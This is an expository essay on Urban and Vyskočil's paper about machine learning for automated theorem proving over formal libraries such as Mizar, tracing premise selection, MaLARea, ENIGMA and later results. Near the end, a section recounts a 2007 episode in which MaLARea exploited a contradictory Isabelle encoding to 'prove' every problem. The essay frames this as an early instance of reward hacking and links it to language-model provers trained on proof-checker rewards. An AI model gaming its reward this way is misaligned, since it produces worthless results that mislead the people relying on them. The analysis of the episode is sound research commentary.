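# Urban and Vyskočil's "Theorem Proving in Large Formal Mathematics as an Emerging AI Field"

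## The essay and the dispute over AI in formal mathematics

*Theorem Proving in Large Formal Mathematics as an Emerging AI Field* is an essay by the computer scientists Josef Urban, then at Radboud University Nijmegen, and Jiří Vyskočil, of the Czech Technical University in Prague. They posted it in 2012, and Springer published it in 2013 in a volume of essays in memory of William McCune, who wrote the theorem-proving program Otter. Urban and Vyskočil claim that large collections of machine-checked mathematics are the best material yet available for combining learning from examples with logical proof, two branches of AI that had developed separately. They spend much of the essay surveying experiments that began in 2003, and the rest arguing with earlier thinkers on computers and mathematics, some of whom saw little need for AI in the subject.

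### Basic ideas

A formal library is a large collection of definitions, theorems and proofs in a language so strict that a computer can check every step. People write such proofs in a proof assistant, a program that accepts a line if it follows from what stands before it and rejects the line if it does not. Mizar, Isabelle, HOL Light and Lean are proof assistants. One small theorem in Mizar's library, with the label COMPLEX1:28, concerns complex numbers, which have a real part (Re) and an imaginary part (Im):

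> Re(a + ib) = a and Im(a + ib) = b, for all real numbers a and b.

Few textbooks would call this a theorem, but a formal library has to contain it, or something that implies it, because a proof that assumed it without justification would fail the check.

A user gives an automated prover a conjecture and some premises, which are earlier theorems and definitions it may use, and the prover searches for a proof by itself. Otter and its successors E, SPASS and Vampire work by contradiction. They add the denial of the conjecture to the premises and derive consequences until two of them contradict each other. The mathematician Desmond Fearnley-Sander (1996), in *Automated Theorem Proving and Its Prospects*, illustrated this with Socrates. The prover derives "Socrates is mortal" from the premises that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man. This contradicts the denial, "Socrates is not mortal",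 which completes the proof. With hundreds of premises, each new consequence can combine with many others, and there may be too many consequences for any computer to handle before the prover finds a contradiction.

Provers use deduction, which derives conclusions that must be true if the premises are. Induction here means learning general patterns from examples, which yields likely guesses. (Mathematicians also use the word for a method of proof that establishes a statement for the first number and then shows that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. That method is called "mathematical induction" below.) A program that has learned from thousands of earlier proofs may guess which premises will help prove a new theorem, but it takes deduction to check whether the theorem follows from them.

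### What provers could do alone

Art Quaife was the optimist among the earlier writers. In *Automated Deduction in von Neumann-Bernays-Gödel Set Theory* (1992), he listed more than 400 theorems of elementary set theory that he had proved with Otter and predicted that "such crushers as Riemann's hypothesis and Goldbach's conjecture" would one day be within reach of such programs. The first is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, and the second is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. His reasons were that provers were improving steadily, the computation a dollar could buy was doubling about every two years, and, on one extrapolation, a $1000 computer would match the computing power of a human brain by 2030. Lawrence Paulson (2022), in *Formalising mathematics in set theory*, called the prediction "a little ambitious". Quaife had addressed it to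 those who "arrange to stick around", an allusion to life extension, and Paulson jokingly allowed him a couple of centuries more.

Quaife's own runs show a problem that faster hardware would not have fixed, which was finding the few facts a proof needs among the many available. To prove Cantor's theorem (no function maps a set onto the set of all its subsets), Otter had 352 earlier theorems in memory and used eight of them. Quaife's hardest theorem, about combining two structure-preserving functions, took more than twenty runs over a week. Between runs he adjusted the numerical weights Otter used to prioritize expressions, and the final run lasted 158 seconds. With almost all of those weights removed and only the eighteen clauses the proof needed loaded, Otter finished in 4.6 seconds.

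Quaife could choose those eighteen only because he already had the proof. But he was right to think that the main obstacle to full automation was choosing the weights, and that this was closely tied to the problem of finding which of many earlier theorems are relevant to the one being proved. Urban later applied machine learning to this second problem, which is called premise selection.

Fearnley-Sander, reviewing the book Quaife based on this work, was impressed by it but unconvinced by Quaife's hopes. The book's proof that the square root of 2 is irrational is only 25 lines long, but it relies on thirteen lemmas. Otter had picked these from some four hundred earlier theorems, but Quaife had decided which theorems to prove and in what order, drawing on centuries of other people's mathematics. Fearnley-Sander considered Quaife's part most of the work. A deep theorem needs a developed theory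 around it, with good definitions and more basic results, and he saw no sign that a prover asked to prove Fermat's last theorem would work out the theory of elliptic functions to do so. He did not count this against machines in particular, since people can't prove hard theorems from nothing either.

In the same review, Fearnley-Sander also discusses Shang-Ching Chou's work on Euclidean geometry. Otter took 555 seconds and used 23 earlier results to prove Quaife's hardest geometry theorem, that the diagonals of a rectangle bisect each other. Chou had meanwhile programmed an algebraic method of the Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-Tsun, which proved hundreds of geometry theorems without any lemmas, including some that people find hard. Fearnley-Sander thought Chou's work might well be the major achievement of the whole field so far. It is a strong argument for building deep knowledge of one domain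 into a prover by hand. Urban and Vyskočil quote the review's passage on great theorems and great theories at length but omit its discussion of Chou.

McCune expected less of Otter than Quaife did. McCune (2003), in *OTTER 3.3 Reference Manual*, told users that the program could not do much in number theory, calculus or plane geometry, the areas where students first meet proofs. His reasons were that interesting problems in number theory usually need mathematical induction, that those in calculus usually need higher-order functions (functions that take other functions as inputs, as differentiation does), and that the first-order axioms for geometry are impractical. Otter worked in first-order logic, in which "for all" ranges over individual objects and not over functions or properties. McCune nevertheless added in brackets that Quaife had proved many interesting theorems in two of the three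 areas. Two of McCune's reasons concern what Otter's logic can comfortably express, so a much faster computer would not have removed them.

### A library without AI

Another group wanted to get mathematics into the computer first and cared little how this was done. *The QED Manifesto* (1994) proposed a single computer system to hold all important mathematical knowledge and techniques, with every entry checked mechanically. The manifesto is anonymous, though according to Paulson, people said the computer scientist Robert Boyer was the driving force.

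The QED Manifesto gave nine reasons for building a formal library of mathematics. Mathematics had grown too large for any one person to understand, and few people, if any, would ever understand the whole classification of the finite simple groups. Engineers could use the system to model microprocessors and airliners reliably, and students could practise proofs against a checker instead of a tutor. Journals were printing somewhere between 50,000 and 100,000 mathematical papers a year, with an unknown number of errors and repetitions among them. The library would also make explicit what the manifesto called "mathlore", knowledge so basic that nobody teaches it or writes it down. The manifesto suggested that the foremost motive might be cultural, and compared the finished system to the pyramids.

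AI had a small part in this plan, for good reason. A simple program would check every proof from first principles, so the soundness of the library didn't depend on whether a person, an unintelligent program or an intelligent one had supplied the proof. The project also didn't have to wait for intelligent programs. Its proponents estimated that formalizing mathematics would take experts with the tools of the day at most ten times what a skilled mathematician needs to write out a proof at the level of an advanced undergraduate textbook. The project lacked people willing to do the work, and "some of us" complained that many possible contributors had been "distracted away by the enticing lure of AI or AR" (AR being automated reasoning). The proponents granted that the grand visions of AI were more interesting than a completed library, but still thought the library worth having.

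Urban and Vyskočil call this opinion conservative, which fits the passage they quote but is a little unfair to the whole document. *The QED Manifesto* also lists "too little heuristic search support" among the faults of existing systems and says that some automated tools will almost certainly be necessary. Its ninth reason includes the hope that mathematicians will analyze the structure of the library, perhaps statistically, to discover trends and forecast developments. The manifesto describes human readers doing this, but a learning program does something rather similar.

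### Two sides of the same coin

Urban and Vyskočil replied that formalization and automation are two aspects of the same thing and listed three kinds of benefit from linking them.

The obvious benefit is to proof assistants. Provers and learning programs can search a library for relevant results, give hints, and prove lemmas that a person would otherwise have to spell out. This answers the manifesto's worry about labour, because if the project has too few contributors, a tool that saves them work helps the project rather than distracting from it.

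Automated reasoning also gains from large formal libraries. Urban and Vyskočil say that research on proving things over very large bodies of knowledge stays "painfully theoretical" until such a body exists to experiment on. Most provers had been developed on problems with a handful of axioms, whereas mathematicians know a great deal about their subject before they start and use it all the time. The paper draws here on Fearnley-Sander's sceptical point that great theorems require great theories. If that is right, a prover that starts from bare axioms is attempting something no human attempts, and a formal library can give it the theories. This is a clever use of the point but only a partial answer to it, because the library supplies theories that people have already made, and Fearnley-Sander also asked who would make the next one.

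Urban and Vyskočil call the third benefit, to AI in general, the strongest long-term motivation for the work. Research on deduction and research on induction had so far benefited little from each other's progress, though people use both together. Someone stuck on a problem gets an idea from analogy or memory, tries to prove it, sees exactly where the proof fails, and comes up with a better idea. Building a machine that does this requires a large store of human thought, since a learning program given a dozen proofs has almost nothing to generalize from. The contents must also have what they call "precise and deep semantics", an exact meaning that a program can reason with. These properties rarely occur together, since a newspaper archive is too inexact for a prover to derive anything from it with certainty, and a textbook set of axioms is far too small to learn from. In 2012, formal libraries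 came closest to having both.

Neither property would have helped if the provers could not read the library, and this was a major reason for choosing Mizar. Andrzej Trybulec and his team started developing the Mizar language and its proof checker in Poland in the early 1970s, and began building a library in it in 1989. By 2012 the library held over 1100 articles, with more than 50,000 theorems and 10,000 definitions. The QED circle had often pointed to it as a prototype, and Paulson recalls their astonishment at how much mathematics somebody had already formalized in a system they had never heard of.

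The Mizar library was attractive partly for its size and partly because it is all built on set theory in first-order logic, the language used by provers descended from Otter. The Mizar team had also kept the notation consistent and the articles interconnected, so that a proof in one field could draw on results from another. They had built the checker around a single rule of justification that is meant to be obvious to a human reader, which keeps the steps of a proof fairly uniform. MPTP, Urban's translation of the library into problems for provers, still had to deal with many peculiarities. In 2012 its handling of arithmetic was crude, and its handling of statements that go beyond first-order logic was incomplete. Urban and Vyskočil did not claim that Mizar was the only suitable system, and some of their tools already ran on data from Isabelle and from SUMO, a formal catalogue of general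 concepts. In the first large trial, provers given the premises of the human proof re-proved 41% of the Mizar theorems.

### The quarrel of 2017

Five years later, in *AI at CADE/IJCAR*, Urban (2017) accused the automated-reasoning community, whose main conferences are CADE and IJCAR, of avoiding statistical methods "like a disease". He began with two of his own papers that IJCAR had rejected. One presented an evolutionary method that improved the automatic mode of the prover E by 25%. The other was on MaLARea, a learning system that had won the large-library division of the provers' 2013 competition by 77%, the widest margin in any division since 2000. He reported that some reviewers asked who cared about competitions and benchmarks.

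He argued that mathematicians learn a huge number of rules of thumb, most of them vague and dependent on context. Occasionally somebody makes one precise enough to become a decision procedure, an algorithm that always stops with the right answer for a limited class of statements, but the great majority never get that far. A community that studies only the precise ones will therefore miss most of what proving a theorem involves, and it will never finish encoding the rest by hand. He wrote that nobody could prove that the Go program AlphaGo had a complete strategy, and nobody cared. He singled out SMT solvers, which combine a general logical engine with specialized procedures for particular theories. When he heard in 2006 that "specialized solvers for ten or so theories" were to be a leading challenge for the field, he had wanted to scream. He was equally harsh about the Mizar community, which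 had ignored a list of proposals he made to it in 2004.

The work he attacked has a long history and able defenders. Jeremy Avigad recalls in *Automated Reasoning for Mathematics* that a decision procedure for a part of arithmetic was published in 1929 and that Alfred Tarski found one for the real numbers in 1930, before there were computers to run either. Decision procedures are appealing because when one finds no proof, none exists, whereas a search with learned guidance may miss a proof because of bad guesses. Completeness is a weaker guarantee, that the method will find a proof if one exists and time is unlimited, but it still lets a researcher conclude that a failure lies in the search and not in the rules.

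Christoph Weidenbach, one of the developers of SPASS, compared two ways of combining provers in *Do Portfolio Solvers Harm?* (2017), presented at the same workshop for which Urban wrote. In the first, a program picks a solver based on a problem's surface features, typically using machine learning on earlier problems, and the solvers never exchange results. Weidenbach held that this wins competitions with many varied and fairly easy problems but contributes nothing to scientific progress. In the second, of which SMT is his main example, the solvers pass results to one another, and somebody has to work out a theory of when the combination is sound and complete. He credited this approach with an enormous effect on the field over the previous decade. His target is narrower than Urban's whole programme, since choosing a solver is different from choosing premises from a library, but he did cite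 one of Urban's papers as an example of choosing solvers by machine learning.

A reviewer of Urban's text objected to "the denigration of SMT throughout". In a footnote, Urban answered that he used the best SMT solvers himself, thought them useful building blocks, and modified them with learning algorithms. He also did not oppose formalizing mathematics or encoding special methods by hand, because all of that work would become data for AI systems to learn from. But he had not believed since his 1998 master's thesis that inventing automation for one theory after another would scale to the whole of mathematics. Chou's geometry prover shows how far a single hand-built method can go in its own domain, but not how many domains allow such a method, and Urban's objection depends on that number.

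Urban did not attend the workshop, but *A Report of ARCADE 2017*, by its organizers Reger and Traytel (2017), shows that the discussion touched on his questions. One participant attributed machine learning's "cheap successes" mainly to better hardware, software, education and data. Urban could have agreed with much of this, since he had been saying that a formal library provides better data. In another session, someone observed that industrial users care more about usability and efficiency than about completeness, which somewhat weakens the other side's case for guaranteeing completeness.

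Stephan Schulz, the developer of the prover E, gave the most useful testimony. He wrote that better search heuristics had been the greatest source of progress in thirty years. Reger and Traytel report that he backed this with measurements on E, where changes to the logical rules and to the code had brought only modest gains. This supports Urban on the importance of search heuristics, but less on how they are developed. Schulz (2017) writes in *We know (nearly) nothing! But can we learn?* that most of them came from developers' experience and testing, and that automated optimization had only begun to add to them.

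### Where the views part

Much of this dispute is about taste and who gets published, but some of it can be tested against evidence. Quaife's run with eighteen clauses suggests that a program that could pick good premises would find many more proofs. The run doesn't show whether a program can learn to pick them from a library, and Fearnley-Sander doubted that anyone could automate the choice of lemmas.

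The manifesto and Urban and Vyskočil's essay also rely on the proof check for different things. The manifesto uses it to make the origin of a proof irrelevant, but warns that no mechanical method can guarantee that a formula expresses what its user means. Urban and Vyskočil also want to use the check to judge whether a learner's advice was good, and then feed the successful proofs back to the learner as new examples. Any flaw in the translation or the checking would then affect the training too.

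The library itself holds finished theories, in the order and form their makers chose. It leaves out the false starts and the reasons for the definitions, which Fearnley-Sander would have counted as the real work. Urban and Vyskočil bet that the finished proofs are enough to learn from, at least to begin with. Schulz agreed with them about learning, and in 2017 he still regarded what to learn from as the key question.

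## Whether learning from a library helps a machine find proofs

Mizar authors can leave many facts out of their proofs, such as that every natural number is a real number, because the checker keeps track of the types of objects and fills in such facts itself. An automated prover doesn't have these facts built in, and a problem may be impossible to prove if one is missing. So besides rewriting each theorem in first-order logic, MPTP takes the theorems and definitions that the author cited, adds background facts about the symbols in them, and repeats this until there is nothing new to add. Kaliszyk and Urban (2013), who tested provers on the whole Mizar library, found that a Mizar proof cites 12 facts on average, while the problem MPTP makes from it contains 328 formulas.

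### Re-proving and the hammer setting

In re-proving, the prover receives the premises of the human proof. In the hammer setting, the system has to choose premises from every earlier theorem in the library, as it would for an author with a new conjecture. Alama, Heskes and colleagues (2011) measured how much harder this is in *Premise Selection for Mathematics by Corpus Analysis and Kernel Methods*. Their benchmark, MPTP2078, consists of 2,078 related theorems from 33 Mizar articles, with about 32 premises each for re-proving and nearly 2,000 in the hammer setting. With ten seconds per theorem, Vampire proved 1,105 from the human premises but only 548 in the hammer setting, even with SInE, a hand-written filter that picks premises by their symbols.

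Urban's 41% from 2003 was a re-proving result on 27,449 theorems, obtained with the first version of MPTP, which still made translation errors. In 2005 he repeated the test with a new version on 12,529 theorems, leaving out every article that relied on Mizar's built-in arithmetic. Mizar's checker does sums such as 2 + 3 = 5 itself, and MPTP could not yet pass the results to the provers, so a prover might have failed on such a theorem only because it lacked those facts. With a limit of 20 seconds, E proved 4,309 theorems and SPASS 3,850. Together they proved 4,854, or 39%.

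By 2007, newer versions of E and SPASS, with a 60-second limit, proved 6,500 of the same theorems. Vampire and a variant of it brought the total to 7,694 (61%). Urban and Vyskočil attribute the rise to stronger provers and to MPTP's better pruning of unnecessary premises. The longer time limit must have helped too. These runs did not use learning from earlier proofs.

### Learning which premises to use

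Giving a prover thousands of premises was usually hopeless in 2005, so for the hammer setting Urban had a learning program choose them. The program used a statistical method called naive Bayes, which works from a record of earlier proofs. For each theorem, the record lists the features of its statement (the symbols and expressions that occur in it) and the premises that its proof used. Alama and colleagues write out how the method scores a candidate premise p for a new conjecture. In slightly simplified notation:

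> score(p) = ln [P(p) / P(not p)] + Σ ln [P(t | p) / P(t | not p)]

P(p) is the share of earlier proofs that use p. P(t | p) is the share of theorems containing feature t among those whose proofs use p, and P(t | not p) is the share among the other theorems. The sum runs over the features t of the conjecture. A premise scores well if many proofs use it, or if the conjecture's features are more common among theorems whose proofs use it than among the others. The method is "naive" because it treats features as independent, though "limit" and "sequence" tend to occur together, but it needs little more than counting, so it is fast enough for a big library.

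Suppose, with invented numbers, that a library contains 1,000 proved theorems and that the conjecture has two features, lim (limit) and Re (real part). Three premises might score as follows:

| Invented premise | Proofs using it | Share with lim: users / others | Share with Re: users / others | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of a sum of complex sequences | 20 | 55% / 5% | 60% / 10% | 0.3 |
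| Every set is a subset of itself | 200 | 6% / 6% | 11% / 11% | −1.4 |
| Real part of a product | 50 | 6% / 6% | 30% / 10% | −1.8 |

The limit theorem starts with a low score, ln(20/980) = −3.9, because so few proofs use it. But lim is eleven times as common among the theorems that needed the limit theorem as among the others, which adds 2.4, and Re is six times as common, which adds 1.8. The fact about subsets is unrelated to the conjecture but still ranks above the one about real parts, because proofs use it so often. The system then gives the prover as many of the top-ranked premises as it estimates the prover can handle.

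With premises chosen this way, E and SPASS proved 2,408 of the 12,529 theorems (19%), about half as many as they had re-proved from the premises of the human proofs. Of these 2,408 proofs, 329 used fewer premises than the human proof did.

A good example comes from a later comparison of 9,141 automatically found proofs with the human ones. The theorem COMSEQ_3:40 concerns a sequence of complex numbers cₙ = aₙ + ibₙ:

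> If cₙ converges, then aₙ and bₙ converge, lim aₙ = Re(lim cₙ) and lim bₙ = Im(lim cₙ).

Human and machine proved the convergence of aₙ and bₙ in the same way. For the two equations, the human author went back to the definition of a limit, which requires that for every positive number ε, however small, all terms from some point on lie within ε of the limit. The author then had to find such a point for any given ε. The machine used an earlier theorem instead, COMSEQ_3:39, which says that if aₙ and bₙ converge, then lim cₙ = lim aₙ + i lim bₙ. Taking the real part of both sides gives

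> Re(lim cₙ) = Re(lim aₙ + i lim bₙ) = lim aₙ,

where the last step is COMPLEX1:28, the small theorem about real and imaginary parts quoted near the start. The imaginary part works the same way. Somebody had already done the work with ε for the neighbouring theorem, and the machine reused it. This is a modest discovery, and it surely helped that theorem 39 comes immediately before theorem 40. But a test that merely compared the machine's premises with the author's would have marked it as a mistake.

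None of this shows that learning beats a good hand-written filter. The work of Alama and colleagues on MPTP2078 is better evidence for that. They first cleaned up the training data by removing facts from each Mizar article's background and rerunning the checker until nothing more could be removed. They then replaced naive Bayes, which only adds up the effects of single features, with a kernel method, which compares whole statements for similarity and can pick up combinations of features. Together, the two changes led to 50% more proofs than Vampire found with SInE.

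People writing Mizar articles could soon use such tools as they worked. *ATP and Presentation Service for Mizar Formalizations* (Urban, Rudnicki and Sutcliffe, 2011) describes an online service that fills in the references for a step within seconds when the user types "by;" after it. The service could not prove a very simple theorem about graphs directly, but once the user had written out three intermediate claims, it justified each of them, and then the theorem, almost immediately. By default it ran Vampire with SInE, and learning had only a supporting role, through a naive Bayes program that offered hints when the provers failed.

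### MaLARea's feedback loop

In the 2005 experiment the program learned from proofs that already existed. MaLARea, the system that later won the 2013 competition, also learns from the proofs it finds. It starts with a large set of related conjectures and a time limit for the whole set, and works through them in a loop, which Urban and Vyskočil and *Machine Learner for Automated Reasoning 0.4 and 0.5* (2014) describe:

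1. A learner (naive Bayes in the early versions) ranks the available premises for each unsolved conjecture.
2. Provers, originally E and SPASS, try each conjecture with a limited number of the top-ranked premises and a short time limit.
3. When a prover succeeds, the premises in its proof become a new training example.
4. When an attempt fails, it may still produce a countermodel, a small mathematical structure in which all the chosen premises are true and the conjecture is false. MaLARea keeps this too, because any set of premises that proves the conjecture must include one that is false in that structure.
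5. The learner retrains on the new information, and the provers try again with other numbers of premises and other time limits.

Proving one theorem can make a related one easier for MaLARea to prove. Its loop ends when it has solved every problem, run out of time, or tried every permitted combination without learning anything new.

Kaliszyk and Urban give figures for a loop of this kind over the whole Mizar library. Vampire first proved 27,842 theorems (48%) from the problems MPTP had made for re-proving. Five further passes, each learning from the proofs found so far, raised this to 29,519, then 30,889, 31,599, 32,010 and 32,165 (55.6%). The second pass added 1,677 theorems and the sixth only 155. Part of the early gain must be due to two more provers, E and Z3, which were added after the first pass. So the loop does find new proofs, but with the learners of 2013 its gains had become small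 by the sixth pass.

### Guidance inside the search

MaLARea picks the premises but does not guide the prover's search. Urban, Vyskočil and Štěpánek (2011), in *MaLeCoP Machine Learning Connection Prover*, used a learner to guide the search itself. They built on leanCoP, a small prover that works backwards from the conjecture. At each step leanCoP takes an open goal and looks for a clause (a statement of the form "A or B or not C") that would settle it, possibly leaving new goals. Usually many clauses fit, and a wrong choice can waste a lot of time. In MaLeCoP, the prover sends a description of its current position to a separate program, the advisor, which uses a learner trained on earlier successes and failures to recommend clauses.

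The test set came from the MPTP Challenge, a contest announced in 2006 with 252 related problems that together lead to one half of the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, a classic result of topology. Contestants had 21 hours for the whole set, so that a system could learn from its early successes. A year later leanCoP won, and its strength was working backwards from the goal. By 2012, though, MaLARea had the best results on these problems.

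Urban and Vyskočil report that MaLeCoP's searches on the Challenge problems took about 20 times fewer inferences on average than unguided ones. But even naive Bayes, a fast method, took about 1,000 times as long to give advice as leanCoP took for one basic step, so the prover could request advice only at crucial points. If guidance shortens a search from 20,000 steps to 1,000, but each piece of advice takes as long as 1,000 steps, 19 requests use up all the time saved. Counting inferences therefore isn't enough to show whether the advice is worth having. A faster successor, which Kaliszyk and Urban describe in *FEMaLeCoP*, provided better evidence. On MPTP2078, leanCoP proved 574 theorems, and the successor proved 90 that leanCoP could not.

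### Mizar in 2013 and 2023

Comparisons with the early experiments are rough, because the 2005 figures cover 12,529 theorems without arithmetic and were obtained with older provers and different time limits. From 2013 on, the numbers are easier to compare. That year, Kaliszyk and Urban ran 14 methods in parallel for 30 seconds on nearly 58,000 Mizar theorems, each method combining a prover with a way of selecting premises. In the hammer setting, these methods together proved 40.6% of the theorems. The previous best on the whole library was 18%, but that came from a single method, so it is fairer to compare it with the 27.3% proved by their own best single method.

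The approach also worked outside Mizar. In *Learning-Assisted Automated Reasoning with Flyspeck*, Kaliszyk and Urban (2012) applied it to the library built in HOL Light to verify the Kepler conjecture, a claim about the densest way to pack spheres. Their system proved 39% of 14,185 theorems without human help, learning for each theorem only from earlier parts of the library.

In *MizAR 60 for Mizar 50* (2023), Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues repeated the 2013 Mizar evaluation on the same version of the library, again with a total of 420 seconds of processor time per theorem. In the hammer setting, they proved 58.4% of the 2,896 theorems kept out of the training data. One method running for 30 seconds did about as well as all fourteen methods together had in 2013. The conditions were slightly easier, since the neural networks ran on graphics processors and most of the premise selectors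 could learn from proofs written later than the theorem at hand, but these differences are unlikely to explain a rise of 18 percentage points. In 2014 Urban had offered to bet up to 10,000 euros that such systems would prove 60% by 2024. The 2023 paper describes that part of the bet as "largely completed", which is fair, if slightly generous.

Over the same decade, the share of theorems that at least one run had proved rose from 56% to over 75%. These figures include proofs from machine-chosen premises as well as human-chosen ones, and they combine the results of months of attempts, so they are not re-proving figures, though people often treat them that way. They show what the methods could prove together, and a user with only a few minutes would prove far less.

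Much of the progress came from ENIGMA, a version of E with learned guidance. E keeps a pool of unprocessed clauses. It repeatedly picks one, combines it with those it has already picked, and adds the results to the pool, which soon holds far more clauses than E can process. ENIGMA trains on earlier searches, using the picked clauses that ended up in the proof as good examples and the other picked clauses as bad ones. The trained model then makes about half of the picks, and E's usual rules make the rest. Another model predicts which pairs of clauses are not worth combining. ENIGMA puts their results in a "freezer" instead of deleting them, in case the model is wrong.

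ENIGMA also deals with the slow advice that held back MaLeCoP. A fast model discards the clearly useless clauses, and a slower, more accurate neural network scores the rest, hundreds at a time. The team ran the feedback loop for months, until the training data held more than three million proofs.

One early success was the theorem that for every natural number there is a larger prime. ENIGMA started with 328 facts and found a proof in six seconds, constructing the number n! + 1 that the argument needs. Premise selection also helped prove that if a prime m divides the n-th Fibonacci number, and n is also prime, then m divides no smaller Fibonacci number. The human proof takes 122 lines and uses mathematical induction, and the provers could not reproduce it. They succeeded when the premise selector found an earlier lemma, that the greatest common divisor of two Fibonacci numbers is the Fibonacci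 number whose position is the greatest common divisor of their positions. Since n is prime, it shares no divisor above 1 with any smaller position, so the greatest common divisor of the two Fibonacci numbers is 1 and m cannot divide both.

To test whether ENIGMA depends on remembering a library's vocabulary, Jakubův and colleagues ran it on 13,370 theorems from 242 newer Mizar articles, more than half of which contain terms absent from its training data. With the premises from the human proofs and 120 seconds per theorem, ENIGMA proved 5,934 theorems, 58% more than the 3,751 proved by ordinary E. On the older library, its advantage had been 56%. The models use only the connections between symbols, not their names, which is probably why the new terms did so little harm.

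### Later results and their limits

Not every later gain came from learning. In *Solving Hard Mizar Problems with Instantiation and Strategy Invention*, Jakubův, Janota and Urban (2024) used cvc5 to raise the share of Mizar theorems proved by at least one system from 75.5% to 80.7%. cvc5 is an SMT solver, the kind of program Urban had complained about in 2017. They relied on its method of handling general statements by substituting particular terms into them, and did not use its specialized procedures for arithmetic. About half of the 3,021 newly proved theorems could be proved with settings that cvc5's developers had already prepared for competitions. The others needed settings found by automatic search, or altered versions of the problems, some with machine-chosen premises.

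The most recent large test on Mizar is in *Teaching Vampire New Tricks* (Chvalovský, Suda and Urban, 2026). In re-proving, with about 12 seconds per problem, Vampire solved 1,543 of 5,000 problems with its default settings and 3,101 with a neural network trained on 15,000 other Mizar problems. This is an impressive gain from a network of only about a megabyte.

The same study found that a network trained on one collection of problems usually made Vampire perform worse on the others than it did with no guidance. Those others included problems from Isabelle and Coq, another proof assistant. Chvalovský and colleagues suspect that the networks mostly learn to handle how each collection encodes its problems. This is compatible with ENIGMA's success on new Mizar articles, which introduced new concepts but went through the same translation. Training one network on all four collections largely solved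 the problem, but took 17 days of computing.

The gain also shrank when the prover could already try many different settings without guidance. On TPTP, a standard collection of problems for provers, the team spent 20 days searching for good settings for Vampire, with and without guidance. Adding the guided versions to the hundreds of unguided ones increased the number of problems solved by only 4.1%, or by 12.2% with a time limit of roughly ten seconds. Some of what learning achieves can therefore also be achieved by trying many unguided settings, but that takes computing power and time that people waiting for an answer seldom have.

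Large language models have since become the leading provers, but programs like Vampire are still useful. *Hammering with Vampire in Lean* (2026) describes a tool that sends problems from Lean to Vampire and turns the answers into proofs that Lean can check. Of 196,083 theorems from Mathlib, Lean's main library, the tool proved 21,158 that no other tool in the comparison could prove within the same limits. However, it must be given its premises, and its developers have not yet added a way to select them from the whole library.

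## Whether a proof check can be trusted to judge the learner

The usual test of a program that chooses premises hides the human proofs and measures how closely the program's choices match the premises used in them. By that standard, the machine's proof of COMSEQ_3:40 was a mistake. Urban and Vyskočil point out that researchers in most of machine learning have to accept such results because they have only training and testing data and no deeper notion of truth. Formal mathematics does have such a notion, so if a prover finds a proof from the learner's premises, those premises were good enough, whatever the author used. The learner may even have improved on the author, as the 329 shorter proofs of 2005 suggest.

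A proof shows that the premises suffice, but a failed attempt is very weak evidence that they don't, because the prover may just have run out of time. The learner's score therefore depends partly on what E or SPASS can prove in 20 seconds, and a learner trained on the results learns which premises suit those provers.

Urban and Vyskočil add the condition that the translation from Mizar must be correct. The prover works only on MPTP's version of a theorem, so a proof of a mistranslated theorem is no evidence that the learner chose well.

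### Errors in the translation

A translation can lose information, so that a theorem no longer follows from its premises. It can also make the premises too strong, so that more follows from them than should.

Lost information is the easier of the two to detect. Suppose the theorem is that the square of a natural number is never negative, and the premise is that the square of a real number is never negative. If the translation omits the fact that natural numbers are real numbers, there is a structure in which some "natural number" is not real and has a negative square. The premise is true in this structure but the theorem is false, so the theorem can't be proved from the premise. Logicians call such a problem counter-satisfiable.

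In the 2003 trial, SPASS showed that 625 of the 27,449 problems (2.3%) were counter-satisfiable. Mizar had accepted all of these theorems, so the errors probably came from MPTP, whose first version took many shortcuts. SPASS had only a fairly short time for each problem, so the real number may well have been higher. Urban and Vyskočil also feared that a few wrongly translated terms could affect many more problems in later experiments, which were to replace lemmas with their proofs.

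The 2005 rerun found no counter-satisfiable problems among 12,529. This is reassuring, but the rerun left out the articles with arithmetic, the last known gap in the translation, and the provers found neither a proof nor a countermodel for 7,675 of the problems. The test also can't detect premises that contradict each other. No structure makes such premises true, so no countermodel exists, and a translation containing a contradiction would pass the test and produce a high success rate.

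### The Isabelle episode of 2007

In an unpublished experiment in 2007, MaLARea worked on Isabelle problems exported by an early version of Sledgehammer, the tool that connects Isabelle to automated provers. MaLARea quickly solved all of them, including some that were supposed to be hard. Lawrence Paulson, Isabelle's original developer, traced this to a deliberate simplification in the export.

Isabelle gives every object a type, such as "natural number" or "set of real numbers", and a general statement applies only to objects of the right type. Writing the types out in first-order logic makes the formulas longer and the provers slower, so Sledgehammer simplified the encoding. Urban and Vyskočil do not give the premises that clashed, but a clash can arise from Isabelle's type with exactly one object. Any two objects of that type are equal. If the encoding drops the type, this becomes "any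 two objects are equal". Then 0 = 1, which contradicts an elementary theorem of arithmetic.

Any statement B follows from a contradiction. If A and "not A" are both premises, then "A or B" follows from A, and B follows because "not A" rules out A. A prover like E needs even fewer steps, because it already works by adding the denial of the conjecture to the premises and searching for a contradiction. Here it can find one without using the denial, so the same few lines "prove" every problem in the set.

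Sledgehammer's users had little risk of accepting a false proof, because Isabelle checks each imported proof and rejects the false ones. Even after this check, the simplified export typically yielded more proofs than the heavier, sound encodings Isabelle also offered. MaLARea, however, trained on whatever the provers reported as proofs, including any false ones.

A standard prover may never combine the clashing premises, particularly if they are two among hundreds and have little to do with the conjecture. A learning loop needs to find the contradiction only once or twice, because each false proof becomes a training example and makes the next one more likely. The naive Bayes score described earlier starts from how often a premise occurs in known proofs. If, in an invented example, MaLARea had solved 100 problems and a clashing premise occurred in five of the proofs, the premise's starting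 score would be ln(5/95) = −2.9. With 50 proofs the score would be 0, and with 90 it would be ln(90/10) = 2.2, high enough to move the premise towards the top for almost any conjecture. Urban and Vyskočil write that MaLARea "focused on fully exploiting" the inconsistency, even in problems where a standard search would have ignored it.

AI researchers now call it reward hacking when a system trained to get a high score gets one without doing what its designers wanted. The 2007 episode is a small, early case of this. MaLARea had no concept of types or of its users' goals. It counted which premises led to successful proofs, and the contradictory ones did. The harm was one worthless set of proofs, which people noticed because the result was too good. If the contradiction had helped with only one problem in twenty, people might have mistaken it for progress.

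The comparison matters more today because several provers built on language models train with a proof assistant's results as their reward (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, *From Solvers to Research*, 2026). The paper also cites audits in which a full check rejected outputs that a quick filter had accepted. An obvious remedy is to have the proof assistant check every proof before the learner trains on it. This was hardly possible for Mizar in 2012, since there was practically no way to bring a prover's proof back into the system.

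### When similar formulas stop looking alike

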